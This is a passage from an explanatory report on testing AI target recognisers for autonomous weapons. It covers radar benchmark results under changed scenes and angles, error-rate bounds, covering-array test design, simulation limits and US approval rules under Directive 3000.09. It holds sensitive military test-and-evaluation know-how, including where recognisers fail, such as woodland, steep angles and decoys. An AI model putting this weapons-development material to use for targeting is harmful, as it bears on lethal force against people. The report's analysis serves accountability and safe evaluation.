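| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | one setting | three other settings | 83.1% | 49.0–84.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 21.8–43.1% |
| Azimuth (side of the vehicle in view) | 0–60° | 60–360° | 21.1% | 14.9–29.0% |
| Scene | sandstone and bare soil | urban, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 12.9–33.6% |

Even the standard accuracy figure is probably too high. Images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, as Shaya notes, so a random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets.

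Changing the scene reduced accuracy the most. All ten networks did worst in woodland, where scores ranged from 2.0% to 27.6% and ConvNeXt scored 4.2%. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in the woodland images, so a person who knew which 11 could score 9.1% by guessing. Seven of the ten networks scored less than that. In a radar image, echoes from a tall tree can overlap those from a vehicle beside it, so the network receives a mixture of the two.

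Shaya's repetition of the scene test shows that its training set, though much smaller than the standard test's, is not the main cause of the fall in accuracy. ConvNeXt scored 96.8% on fresh images from the two training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes, so it had enough images to learn to recognize the vehicles in the training scenes. Shaya also trained a network on the background alone, which scored 75.6% in the training scenes and 6.9% in the new ones. With most of the background hidden, accuracy in the new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the network's use of the background, which had helped in the training scenes, was causing errors in the new ones.

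Hiding the backgrounds recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points. Some background remained in view around each vehicle, but much of the loss probably comes from changes in the image of the vehicle itself, such as overlapping echoes from trees. A recogniser with every background shortcut removed would still fail in most new scenes.

Shaya's ConvNeXt and the one that Liu and colleagues trained both scored above 90% in the standard test, but in woodland Shaya's scored 20.0%, nearly five times as much as the other. Differences in training that hardly affect accuracy in familiar conditions can affect it greatly in unfamiliar ones, so a model's good standard score tells a buyer little about its accuracy in other conditions.

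Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images of various kinds, scored slightly higher than ConvNeXt in the scene test of Liu and colleagues (19.5%) and lower in Shaya's (16.8%). On MSTAR images without the vehicle, it scored 79.2%, six points more than ConvNeXt, which suggests that it had become better at recognising the ground.

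### Viewing angle

Liu and colleagues trained networks at a depression angle of 15 degrees and tested them at steeper ones. One network, ConvNeXt, scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 and 21.3% at 60. Shaya studied the same effect with a fixed number of training images, 230 for each vehicle type, and tried every combination of training angles. Accuracy depended mainly on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a distance of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on new images at that angle.

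These losses look far worse than the MSTAR result, where methods trained at 17 degrees still averaged 98.15% at 30 degrees. But the MSTAR angle test has only three vehicle types, so random guessing would score 33%, and it lacks the varied scenes of the newer dataset. The loss of accuracy thus depends on how hard the task already was, and Shaya's figures don't give a general rate of loss per degree.

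Training at more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. In tests at 45 degrees, networks trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0%, and networks trained at both 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3%. The extra angles might have helped with many more images, but Shaya did not test this.

The results are also relevant to the concern that a recogniser could do well at look-down angles of 20 and 50 degrees but badly at 35. Networks trained at 15 and 60 degrees scored 72.6% on new images at those two angles, but 57.9% at 30 degrees and 56.9% at 45. A tester who interpolated linearly between the two ends of the range would have overestimated accuracy at 30 and 45 degrees by about 15 percentage points.

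The azimuth test gives a stranger pattern. ConvNeXt learned from views between 0 and 60 degrees around the vehicle. Its accuracy in each further sector of 60 degrees was:

| Sector | 60–120° | 120–180° | 180–240° | 240–300° | 300–360° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26.2% | 13.5% | 19.9% | 10.6% | 36.6% |

Accuracy partly recovers at 180 to 240 degrees, probably because a boxy vehicle looks rather similar from opposite sides. Distance from the training conditions is therefore only a rough guide to the error. The example recogniser's list limits the look-down angle but does not mention which side of the vehicle faces the camera. Its author should add an entry for this and include every direction in training and testing, because the unit that launches the weapon cannot control which way an enemy vehicle faces.

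### Gaps that affect only some vehicles

A training set may also contain some vehicles at every angle and others at only a few. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees and images of 10 other types at 15 degrees only. In tests at 60 degrees, the network recognised those 10 types 9.0% of the time, down from 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees. Adding steep-angle images of the other 30 types had therefore lowered accuracy on these 10. The network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types, compared with about 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned to associate a steep view with those 30 types.

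Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications. However, the experiment does not record the score the network gave the vehicle it chose, so the results do not show whether a threshold on the score would have caught these errors.

A weapon could be dangerous if its training images show targets from angles that are missing for other objects. Suppose engineers collected thermal images of the target vehicle at all look-down angles from 20 to 50 degrees but filmed excavators only from 20 to 30 degrees. The network might then treat a steep view as evidence for the target, and the same excavator could score higher as a target at 45 degrees than at 25. Tests on target vehicles would not reveal this, because they would score well at every angle. Testers would have to check excavators at 45 degrees too.

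### Which changes cost most

ConvNeXt scored 8 points below its standard score when the radio band changed, 13 when the polarisation changed, 53 when the depression angle changed, 75 when the azimuth changed and 80 when the scene changed. The polarisation and depression tests both used 24,361 training images and 73,014 test images, so the amount of data cannot explain why the score fell much further in the depression test.

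The rest of the ranking is less secure, because there is no common unit for comparing, say, a change in depression angle with the presence of a wood. The azimuth test also withholds five sixths of all directions from the network, which a sensible developer would not do. Still, changes in geometry and surroundings reduce accuracy much more than changes in the radar signal, and Liu and colleagues report finding no good way to deal with them. For the example recogniser, this is a reason to test the terrain and look-down angle lines early and at many intermediate points.

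These data do not cover several other conditions. The drone flew in light winds and without rain or snow, so the tests do not measure the effect of weather, which is likely to matter more for a thermal camera than for radar. All the vehicles are civilian and undamaged, and none of the tests involves nets or decoys. The vehicles stood some distance apart, and labellers could not mark some that were heavily hidden, so the hardest cases are missing. Each extended test changes only one condition. A unit in a wooded valley may face a new scene, a new angle and wet vehicles together, and these results give no way to calculate the combined loss of accuracy.

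Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, review about 260 publications and conclude that SAR recognition systems remain difficult to use in real operations. They say an effective system should, among other things, generalise to new targets, unseen imaging conditions and different sensors. Several of these researchers also worked on ATRNet-STAR, so their judgement is not independent of its results, but it does show that specialists in the field do not think the 99% scores mean the problem is solved.

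### What armed forces have disclosed

Armed forces have images that universities lack and may have better recognisers than the ones in journals, but they publish very little about accuracy. The best-known figure comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, who in December 2021 described a test of an experimental recogniser. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reported that the recogniser did well under perfect conditions and then failed after a subtle change.

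A passage reproduced in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* describes a program that first worked on data from a sensor with a slanting view, searching for one surface-to-surface missile. The program then received data from a second sensor, which was searching for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

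The 90% is harder to interpret. The Defense One headline presents it as the program's own estimate of its success rate. A later retelling in Air Force Times describes it as the program's confidence in itself and quotes Simpson's remark that it was "confidently wrong". Neither account describes the 90% as an accuracy measured under the original conditions, so the case does not show that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. The retelling also places the 25% "in real conditions", whereas Defense One describes an experimental test. Defense One's account deserves more weight because it is earlier.

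Simpson's example fits the radar results, where a steeper view was also among the most damaging changes, but it cannot confirm them. The sensor, the number of missiles and the angle all changed at once, so nobody can tell which of them reduced accuracy. The figure is also qualified with "maybe about", which makes it much less precise than a stated error rate. To use such a result in a validity envelope, testers would need to know the number of trials, how many missiles the program missed, and how many other objects it wrongly reported as missiles.

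Around 2019, General Mike Holmes, the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said that algorithms for drone video were getting better at identifying people, cars and other objects but were still less reliable than the teams of people who did the same work (Weisgerber, *The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own — Yet*). The radar benchmarks rank networks against each other rather than against trained analysts. A commander who must choose between a recogniser and a human analyst needs to know how both perform on the same images.

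Even an army that wanted to publish its results would struggle to measure accuracy in war, because somebody has to establish what each vehicle really was, and a strike may destroy the evidence. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that labelling radar images takes expert knowledge and that targets often send no identifying signal, so some labels will be wrong. MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR avoid most of this difficulty because their makers knew which vehicles they had put in front of the radar.

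### Deliberate deception

None of the tests above involved an opponent trying to fool the network. A weighted average over conditions, like the earlier 93.5% for dry and rainy test images, predicts results only if the opponent does not choose the conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten conditions are equally common, and that the recogniser finds 95% of vehicles in nine of them and 30% in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5%. If the opponent can produce the tenth condition whenever it likes, the relevant figure is the minimum, 30%.

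Real opponents rarely have that much control. They may not know the recogniser's weak points, and some countermeasures also hinder the vehicles they protect. But the weak points may not be obvious to testers either. Li and colleagues cite studies in which small, deliberate changes to a target's radar image affected recognition. A network may also depend on features no human would think to check, just as the MSTAR networks depended on the ground around the vehicles. Trials that sample conditions as they naturally occur estimate average accuracy, but may never include the condition an opponent would choose.

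## Testing where the limits lie

Testers turn a list of conditions into a validity envelope by varying the conditions, counting the errors at each setting, and declaring the model valid only where the counts support it. The arithmetic is simple, but the number of trials required soon becomes impossibly large, and much of the published work is about coping with this problem.

### Factors, levels and two kinds of error

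Test engineers call a condition that they vary a *factor* and each value they give it a *level*. Rain varies continuously, so they have to pick a few values. For the example recogniser they might choose six factors with four levels each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | 0, 1, 2 and 4 mm/h |
| Visibility | 3, 5, 10 and 20 km |
| Time | dawn, midday, dusk, midnight |
| Range | 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 km |
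| Look-down angle | 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees |
| Side of vehicle in view | front, left, rear, right |

Most other lines stay at their declared values, so no trial has snow cover. The levels include the declared limits because errors are likely to be most common there. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) requires an aircraft's learned model to behave correctly at edge cases, where exactly one parameter has an extreme value, and at the corners of the domain, where several parameters do. For example, a trial in 4 mm/h of rain with everything else mid-range is an edge case, while a trial that combines that rain with 3 km visibility, 2 km range and 20 degrees is at a corner.

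They also define *novelty* as data that lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the author had included one more parameter. The recogniser's list has such a gap, because none of its eighteen lines covers ground temperature. On a hot July afternoon, bare soil can be as warm as a vehicle's hull, which leaves little contrast in a thermal image. A grid of trials will not reliably reveal this kind of gap, because testers vary only the conditions they have listed.

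*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an experimental way to find out which factors matter. The method removes one combination of conditions from the training data, trains a new model from scratch and checks whether it does worse on images with that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct. Season affected only the share found, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. But in the radar tests, viewing angle was among the most damaging changes, so a ranking of factors from one sensor and target should not be applied to another. Each combination requires a new training run, so only someone with the training data can use the method.

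Testers must then measure missed targets and wrong reports separately, because one overall accuracy figure mixes the two. A missed target wastes a sortie or leaves an enemy vehicle in action, while a wrong report may lead to an attack on a farmer. Trials with target vehicles give the miss rate, and trials with excavators, tractors and ambulances give the rate of wrong reports. Testers should include excavators even though the ODD excludes them from the search area, because one may be there anyway.

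*Measuring Reliability*, a training card produced with the UK's defence laboratory Dstl, recommends setting thresholds that balance operational needs against the consequences of failure. It also requires an AI system to be at least as reliable as the people or equipment it replaces. Suppose the ministry buying the recogniser requires it to miss no more than 10% of targets and wrongly report fewer than 1% of look-alikes. The testers must fix the score threshold before they start, because both sets of results would no longer apply if they changed it afterwards.

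### What a clean run of trials supports

If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. This means that a recogniser with an error rate of 1% or more would have had at most about a 5% chance of such a run. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being under 1%, since that also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

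With a single wrong report in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. To support "under 1%", the testers would have needed 473 trials with one error or 628 with two. They must choose the number of trials in advance, because the stated confidence is no longer correct if they keep adding trials after each error until the bound looks acceptable.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of the recogniser, each with a true error rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error, so on average one will pass by luck. A buyer who sees only that version's results can't tell that it passed by luck.

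Even a correct bound of 1% may be too weak. In the earlier harvest example, the search area had 500 civilian machines, so wrong reports on 1% of them would mean five potential attacks on civilians. Reducing the expected number to 0.1 would require a rate of 0.02%, which takes 15,000 trials without a wrong report to support.

A retrained model needs new trials. The US National Academies' report *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023) urged the Air Force to test such systems throughout design, development, deployment and operations. Repeated testing makes the cost of each round more important.

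### From 4,096 combinations to 19

Six factors at four levels make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. At 300 trials each, a full test takes 1,228,800 trials. At 100 trials a day, that would take almost 34 years. Some combinations, such as heavy rain with 20 km visibility, rarely occur, but excluding them would still leave too many to test. If the true error rate were 1% in every combination, about 200 of the 4,096 would still pass by luck.

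The alternative that requires the least testing is to draw 300 trials at random from all the combinations. If none produces an error, the average error rate over that mix is under 1%. But any given combination has a 93% chance of being left out of the sample, so the result reveals almost nothing about particular weak spots.

Covering arrays lie between these extremes. A covering array of strength 2 is a list of tests in which every pair of levels from any two factors appears at least once. For example, at least one test must combine midnight with 4 mm/h of rain, and at least one must combine 2 km range with a rear view. The six factors form 15 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, which makes 240 combinations. Each test contains 15 of them, so 16 tests would be enough if no combination repeated. Some repetition is unavoidable, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*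 (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 19 tests as the smallest possible size. At 300 trials per test, the array requires 5,700 trials. In a balanced array each level appears in four or five of the 19 tests, so the recogniser would undergo at least 1,200 trials in 4 mm/h of rain.

The saving comes from leaving 4,077 of the 4,096 combinations untested. There are also 1,280 possible combinations of three levels. Each test includes 20 of them, so 19 tests can include at most 380, and at least 70% never appear. The recogniser might cope with rain at midnight, rain at 2 km and midnight at 2 km, but fail when all three conditions coincide. Covering every combination of three levels takes at least 64 tests, or 19,200 trials.

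The argument for stopping at pairs comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft paper from the US standards institute NIST, cite a series of studies in which most software failures were caused by one or two parameters, and progressively fewer by three or more. The evidence that learned models behave the same way is much weaker. A programming error usually causes a failure every time its triggering values occur, whereas a recogniser may find nine vehicles under a given combination of conditions and miss the tenth. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, warn that testing each combination once may therefore be inadequate. Lanus and Freeman also point out that models learn relationships between combinations of features, which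 is some reason to expect combinations to matter more than in ordinary code.

The guarantee also depends on how testers define the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) shows for models that answer questions about images. If the recogniser's testers merged rain and visibility into a single weather factor with 16 levels, covering every pair would require testing each kind of weather at each of the four ranges. This would take at least 64 tests and cover every combination of rain, visibility and range. Testers who suspect a particular dangerous interaction can merge factors in this way to make sure the tests cover it.

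A failed test still leaves the cause uncertain, because every test contains 15 pairs of levels. If the recogniser misses half the vehicles in one of the 19 tests, testers have to run more trials that change one level at a time. Lanus and Freeman mention designs that speed up this search, but they knew of no one who had applied them to an AI system.

### Measuring coverage of training and test data

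The same counting of pairs can describe data that already exist. Kuhn and colleagues define combinatorial coverage as the share of all possible combinations of t levels that appear at least once. For a data set D, with Dᵗ the combinations in it and Uᵗ all the valid ones:

coverage = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Kuhn and colleagues give an example with four yes/no parameters, which form 24 pairs of values. A small set of tests covers 19 of these, or 79%. Coverage is uneven, since two of the six parameter pairs appear with all four combinations of values and one appears with only two. They therefore recommend also reporting the lowest coverage for any parameter pair.

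For learned models, the difference between two data sets is often more useful. If S is the training data and T the data from the place of deployment, the share of T's combinations that training lacked is:

difference = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

Researchers at Virginia Tech tried this on a network that detects aircraft in overhead images of California. *Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, 2020) describes about 22,000 images from the south of the state and 10,000 from the north. A network trained on the southern images did worse in the north, but Lanus and Freeman report that one trained on the northern images lost nothing in the south. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. The amount of data does not explain the result, since the northern set was less than half as large. Still, one comparison between two regions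 is weak evidence, because the regions differ in many other ways.

In a more detailed test, Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, the image's average brightness, and its position in a simplified map of the images computed by another network. They counted an image as uncovered if any two of its factor values never appeared together in the training data.

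| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Pairs missing from training | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 24% | 9% |

At each angle the network did much worse on uncovered images, so the measure can direct testers to difficult cases. Cody and colleagues regard their results as refuting other researchers' claim that coverage does not correlate with test error on natural inputs. But the share of the rotated images' pairs missing from the training data was 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95% to 20%. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. A ministry that accepted the recogniser for a new region because only 7% of the region's pairs were missing from the training data could be badly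 wrong about its accuracy there.

What the measure can detect again depends on the choice of factors. Rotation hardly changes the closed loop or the brightness, and Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when map position was left out. If the recogniser's testers don't include which side of the vehicle is in view as a factor, their training data could have full coverage even if every image shows the left flank.

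Coverage also ignores how often a combination appears. One image of a vehicle in rain at midnight counts as much as a thousand, although a single example may have no effect on training. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured frequency in a pilot study with several older learning methods. Uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. Coverage therefore can't replace an error rate, but it is useful for finding missing data and planning trials. In work that Lanus and Freeman describe, adding a few images chosen to fill coverage gaps improved accuracy in a new region more than adding the same number at random.

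### Why frames from one flight are not separate trials

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 1,500 frames during a one-minute pass over an excavator, all showing the same machine in the same field and weather from slowly changing angles. If the recogniser gets one frame right, it will probably get the next one right too, so the second frame adds little information.

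Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If n results come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, every result counts in full, and with ρ = 1 each group counts as one trial. The table applies the formula to some invented test programmes in which no errors occurred.

| Test data | Results | ρ | Effective n | 3/n bound |
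|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes, 1,500 frames each | 30,000 | 0.9 | 22 | 13.5% |
| 20 passes, 1,500 frames each | 30,000 | 0.1 | 199 | 1.5% |
| 30 machines, 10 passes each | 300 | 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 300 machines, 1 pass each | 300 | – | 300 | 1% |

A tester who treated the 30,000 frames as independent would claim an error rate below 0.01%. More frames per pass would barely help, because the effective number of frames from 20 passes cannot exceed 20/ρ. The formula is only a rough guide for very rare errors. A tester also cannot estimate ρ from a run without errors, because every result is the same.

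The safest course is to count each pass as one trial and record an error if the recogniser reports the excavator as a target at any point during it. This also fits how the weapon works, because one wrong report may be enough to start an attack.

Passes can also depend on one another. Three hundred passes over one excavator give a bound for that excavator, but the network may respond quite differently to other excavator models. The MSTAR tests had the same weakness, because one vehicle represented each of eight classes. To get a bound for excavators in general, testers need many different machines and several sites and days. A test programme should therefore report the numbers of machines, sites and days along with the number of passes. The 5,700 trials for the covering array are realistic only if the testers can find that much variety.

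### What simulation can fill in

Simulators can produce every combination in the grid, including ones too rare or dangerous to arrange. The best public evidence on their accuracy comes from radar recognisers trained on simulated images and tested on real ones. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) used two French simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. MOCEM finds the types of reflection that dominate a vehicle's radar image and calculates each with an equation, whereas Salsa traces rays bouncing off the vehicle. Both used the same computer models of the ten MSTAR vehicles, which the researchers downloaded from the internet and did not adjust to match the real test vehicles.

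Recognisers trained on simulated images from MOCEM correctly identified 80.58% of the real MSTAR images, and those trained on simulated images from Salsa identified 86.35%. Training on both raised the score to 87.91%. Surveyed methods, mostly trained on real images, averaged 96.5% on the ten-class test. The recognisers trained on both simulators' images mistook 20.4% of T-72 images for the similar T-62. In a second trial, with different vehicles and another radar, the team that trained the recognisers had never seen the test data, and Camus and colleagues report similar results. Their company develops both simulators, so an independent repetition would be useful.

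The 5.77-point gap between the simulators is the important result for testers. The vehicle models, materials and training method were the same, so the difference came from how each program calculates reflections. Yet Camus and colleagues found it hard to tell simulated images from real ones by eye. A simulated rainstorm that looks convincing to an officer is therefore very little evidence that the recogniser would respond to it as it does to real rain.

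Accuracy can also depend on how closely the simulated vehicle matches the particular one in the test. Earlier researchers reached almost 95% with SAMPLE, a data set whose makers had used detailed records to match each simulated vehicle to the measured one. Camus and co-authors later found that accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable case. Such records would not be available for enemy vehicles, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for a weapon.

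These experiments concern training, but they are also relevant to testing in simulation. If a network trained on simulated images fails on some real ones, the two kinds of image differ in ways that affect its performance, so error rates measured in simulation may also be wrong. Camus and colleagues suggest using scarce real measurements to adjust the simulator and validate the recogniser, rather than to train it.

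Testers can check a simulator one part at a time. *Modeling and Simulation of Autonomous Vehicular Systems at ERDC* (Song, Gates and Fairley, 2025) describes this approach at a US Army research centre, where engineers validate the components of a vehicle simulator before the whole. For the recogniser, testers could compare simulated and measured hull temperatures, then loss of contrast in rain, then camera noise. Song and colleagues add that engineers can extend a model validated in normal cases to rain, fog and dust. That extension needs its own evidence, because a simulator can be accurate in dry air and model raindrops badly.

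As a final check, the testers could fly the 19 combinations in the covering array, reproduce each one in the simulator, and compare the recogniser's error rates. If the rates agree within the statistical uncertainty, the testers can place some trust in the simulator's results for nearby combinations. If the rates disagree in the trials with rain, the testers cannot use the simulator's other results in rain as evidence of a low error rate.

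Simulated trials do not count towards n in the 3/n rule. A million simulated trials without an error show only that the error rate in the simulator is below about 0.0003%. The real rate may be higher, and only real trials can put a limit on the difference. 300 real trials without an error still support only a rate under 1%. Simulation is much more useful for finding failures. If the recogniser fails in simulated rain at midnight and 2 km, testers know which of the 4,077 missing combinations to fly next.

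### Drawing the boundary

Results at 2 mm/h and 4 mm/h of rain may not reliably predict the result at 3 mm/h. In Shaya's radar tests, a straight line between two angles overestimated accuracy by about 15 points. *TestifAI* (2026), which deals with combined disturbances of a model's input, adds that pairwise testing methods aim for coverage and do not predict how disturbances interact. Evidence that interpolation works has to come from tests of the recogniser itself. Testers can fit a curve to some of the results, predict the error rate at settings they left out, and then fly those settings to check the predictions.

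Accuracy usually declines gradually, with no obvious edge in the data, so testers use the permitted error rate to set the limit. In an invented example, the permitted miss rate is 10%, and testers fly 300 independent passes over target vehicles at each of five rain rates, including a newly added level of 3 mm/h.

| Rain | Missed | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm/h | 9 of 300 | 3% | 5.2% |
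| 1 mm/h | 12 of 300 | 4% | 6.4% |
| 2 mm/h | 18 of 300 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 3 mm/h | 24 of 300 | 8% | 11.1% |
| 4 mm/h | 36 of 300 | 12% | 15.5% |

The observed miss rate stays below 10% up to 3 mm/h, but its upper bound passes 10% between 2 and 3 mm/h, so the tested envelope should end at 2 mm/h. If the ministry needs 3 mm/h, it can fund more trials. With 80 misses in 1,000 passes, the observed rate would still be 8%, but the bound would fall to 9.6%. If the true rate at 4 mm/h is 12%, more trials won't make that setting acceptable, and the designers must improve the recogniser or reduce its ODD.

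Kaakai and colleagues apply the same principle when data are missing. In their example, an aircraft system's domain covers take-offs at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Too few data exist for take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to sea level and above. The rest of the system must handle take-offs below sea level.

The limit on wrong reports needs its own boundary, and the envelope is the region where both limits hold. If the recogniser fails only at long range in rain, testers can shorten the permitted range in all weather or only in rain. The conditional limit keeps more of the useful envelope, but it needs trials along its whole edge, and each added condition gives a busy crew another thing to check.

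The written limit also has to allow for errors in measuring conditions during a mission. The testers may have had a rain gauge beside the target, while the unit that launches the weapon relies on a weather radar that can read 0.5 mm/h too low. A radar reading of 2 mm/h could then mean 2.5 mm/h at the target, which the trials do not support. The limit for that unit should be 1.5 mm/h.

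## Approving the limits and reviewing them after changes

The trials support using the example recogniser in rain of up to 2 mm/h, but that limit takes effect only when an official with authority to field the weapon accepts it. The official has to judge whether the trials were realistic and whether the remaining errors are tolerable. Someone must also decide which later changes make the trials out of date. Governments have fairly detailed rules for the initial approval but looser ones for later changes. This is a problem for learned models because their accuracy can fall sharply even when the weapon itself stays the same.

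### Who approves an autonomous weapon in the United States

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reprints it with comments by Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original version in 2012. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

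A weapon that uses the recogniser needs these reviews if its operator can launch it against any vehicle of the target class. Such a weapon is autonomous, because under the directive a model of tank is not a "specific target group". If the weapon can attack only a vehicle or a particular formation that the operator has chosen, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from the reviews, even if its software and error rates are identical. It must still go through the directive's testing.

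That testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. For the recogniser, this means trials with nets and decoys, even though its ODD excludes both. Scharre points out that the 2012 version used the stronger word "ensure". The 2023 version also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The mission condition is sensible, since a weapon could otherwise avoid unintended engagements by never firing, but the directive does not give an acceptable level. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Figures like the recogniser's 10% for missed targets and 1% for wrong reports must therefore come from outside the directive, and an approval that omits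 them leaves the weapon without an approved validity envelope.

The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time frame, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The 2012 version set limits only on time. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that have no limits on time and geography.

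This comes close to requiring an ODD, but the limits come from people's intentions rather than from test results. If a commander intends an attack in 3 mm/h of rain, a weapon that keeps operating at that rate is doing what the commander intended, even though the trials support its use only up to 2 mm/h. Reviewers could prevent this by writing the tested envelope into the approval as one of the weapon's constraints.

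### What reopens a US approval

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Scharre calls the addition of this requirement particularly consequential.

The rule is ambiguous about whether an unmodified weapon needs review when it is used in a new environment. If a unit takes the recogniser from farmland to snow-covered forest, an official could argue that the weapon is the same version and needs no review. The better reading is that a new intended environment counts as a modification, because otherwise there would be little reason for the directive to list environments and countermeasures beside algorithms. But this is disputable, and officials in a hurry have a reason to prefer the narrower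 reading.

Whether a change falls within the original approval also depends on how the first reviewers described what they approved. Approval for "armoured vehicles in Europe" covers snow, nets and harvest traffic, but if the reviewers listed the tested envelope line by line, any of these would take the weapon outside it. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the organisation responsible for the weapon asks. The directive requires officials to document a finding that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but not a finding that an earlier approval still covers a modified weapon.

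Before fielding, the senior officials must also verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in environment, data inputs and use. An approval could give this regime a numerical trigger. Suppose the recogniser's approval assumes a wrong-report rate of at most 1%, and a unit later flies it over 100 different civilian machines that it has identified by other means. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of four or more wrong reports is:

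1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.8%, summing over k = 0 to 3

Four wrong reports would therefore be a good reason to reopen the approval. If the unit repeated the check every week, it would need a stricter trigger, because four wrong reports would eventually occur by chance alone.

It is uncertain how many programmes monitor their systems at all. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the auditors asked about guidelines from 2021 rather than Directive 3000.09,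 so the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Any one of the officials involved may request a waiver, whereas the 2012 wording suggested that they had to ask together. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the 2023 version of the directive within 90 days and to review the new version every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. It also suggests that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

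The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on the department's plans for autonomous weapons as of 2 December and does not mention one. This is weak evidence, because the article is about a new military command and an unpublished revision may exist. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine that April without public disclosure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The requirements a new directive would set on tested conditions are therefore unknown.

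The presidential memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", which a validity envelope can support. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Trials inside the recogniser's ODD cannot demonstrate robustness in this sense. If the revised directive adopts this definition, testers might measure performance beyond the declared limits, which would be useful. But a programme might also cite robustness as a reason to use the weapon there, and the radar tests in new scenes give little support for that.

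### British and European policy

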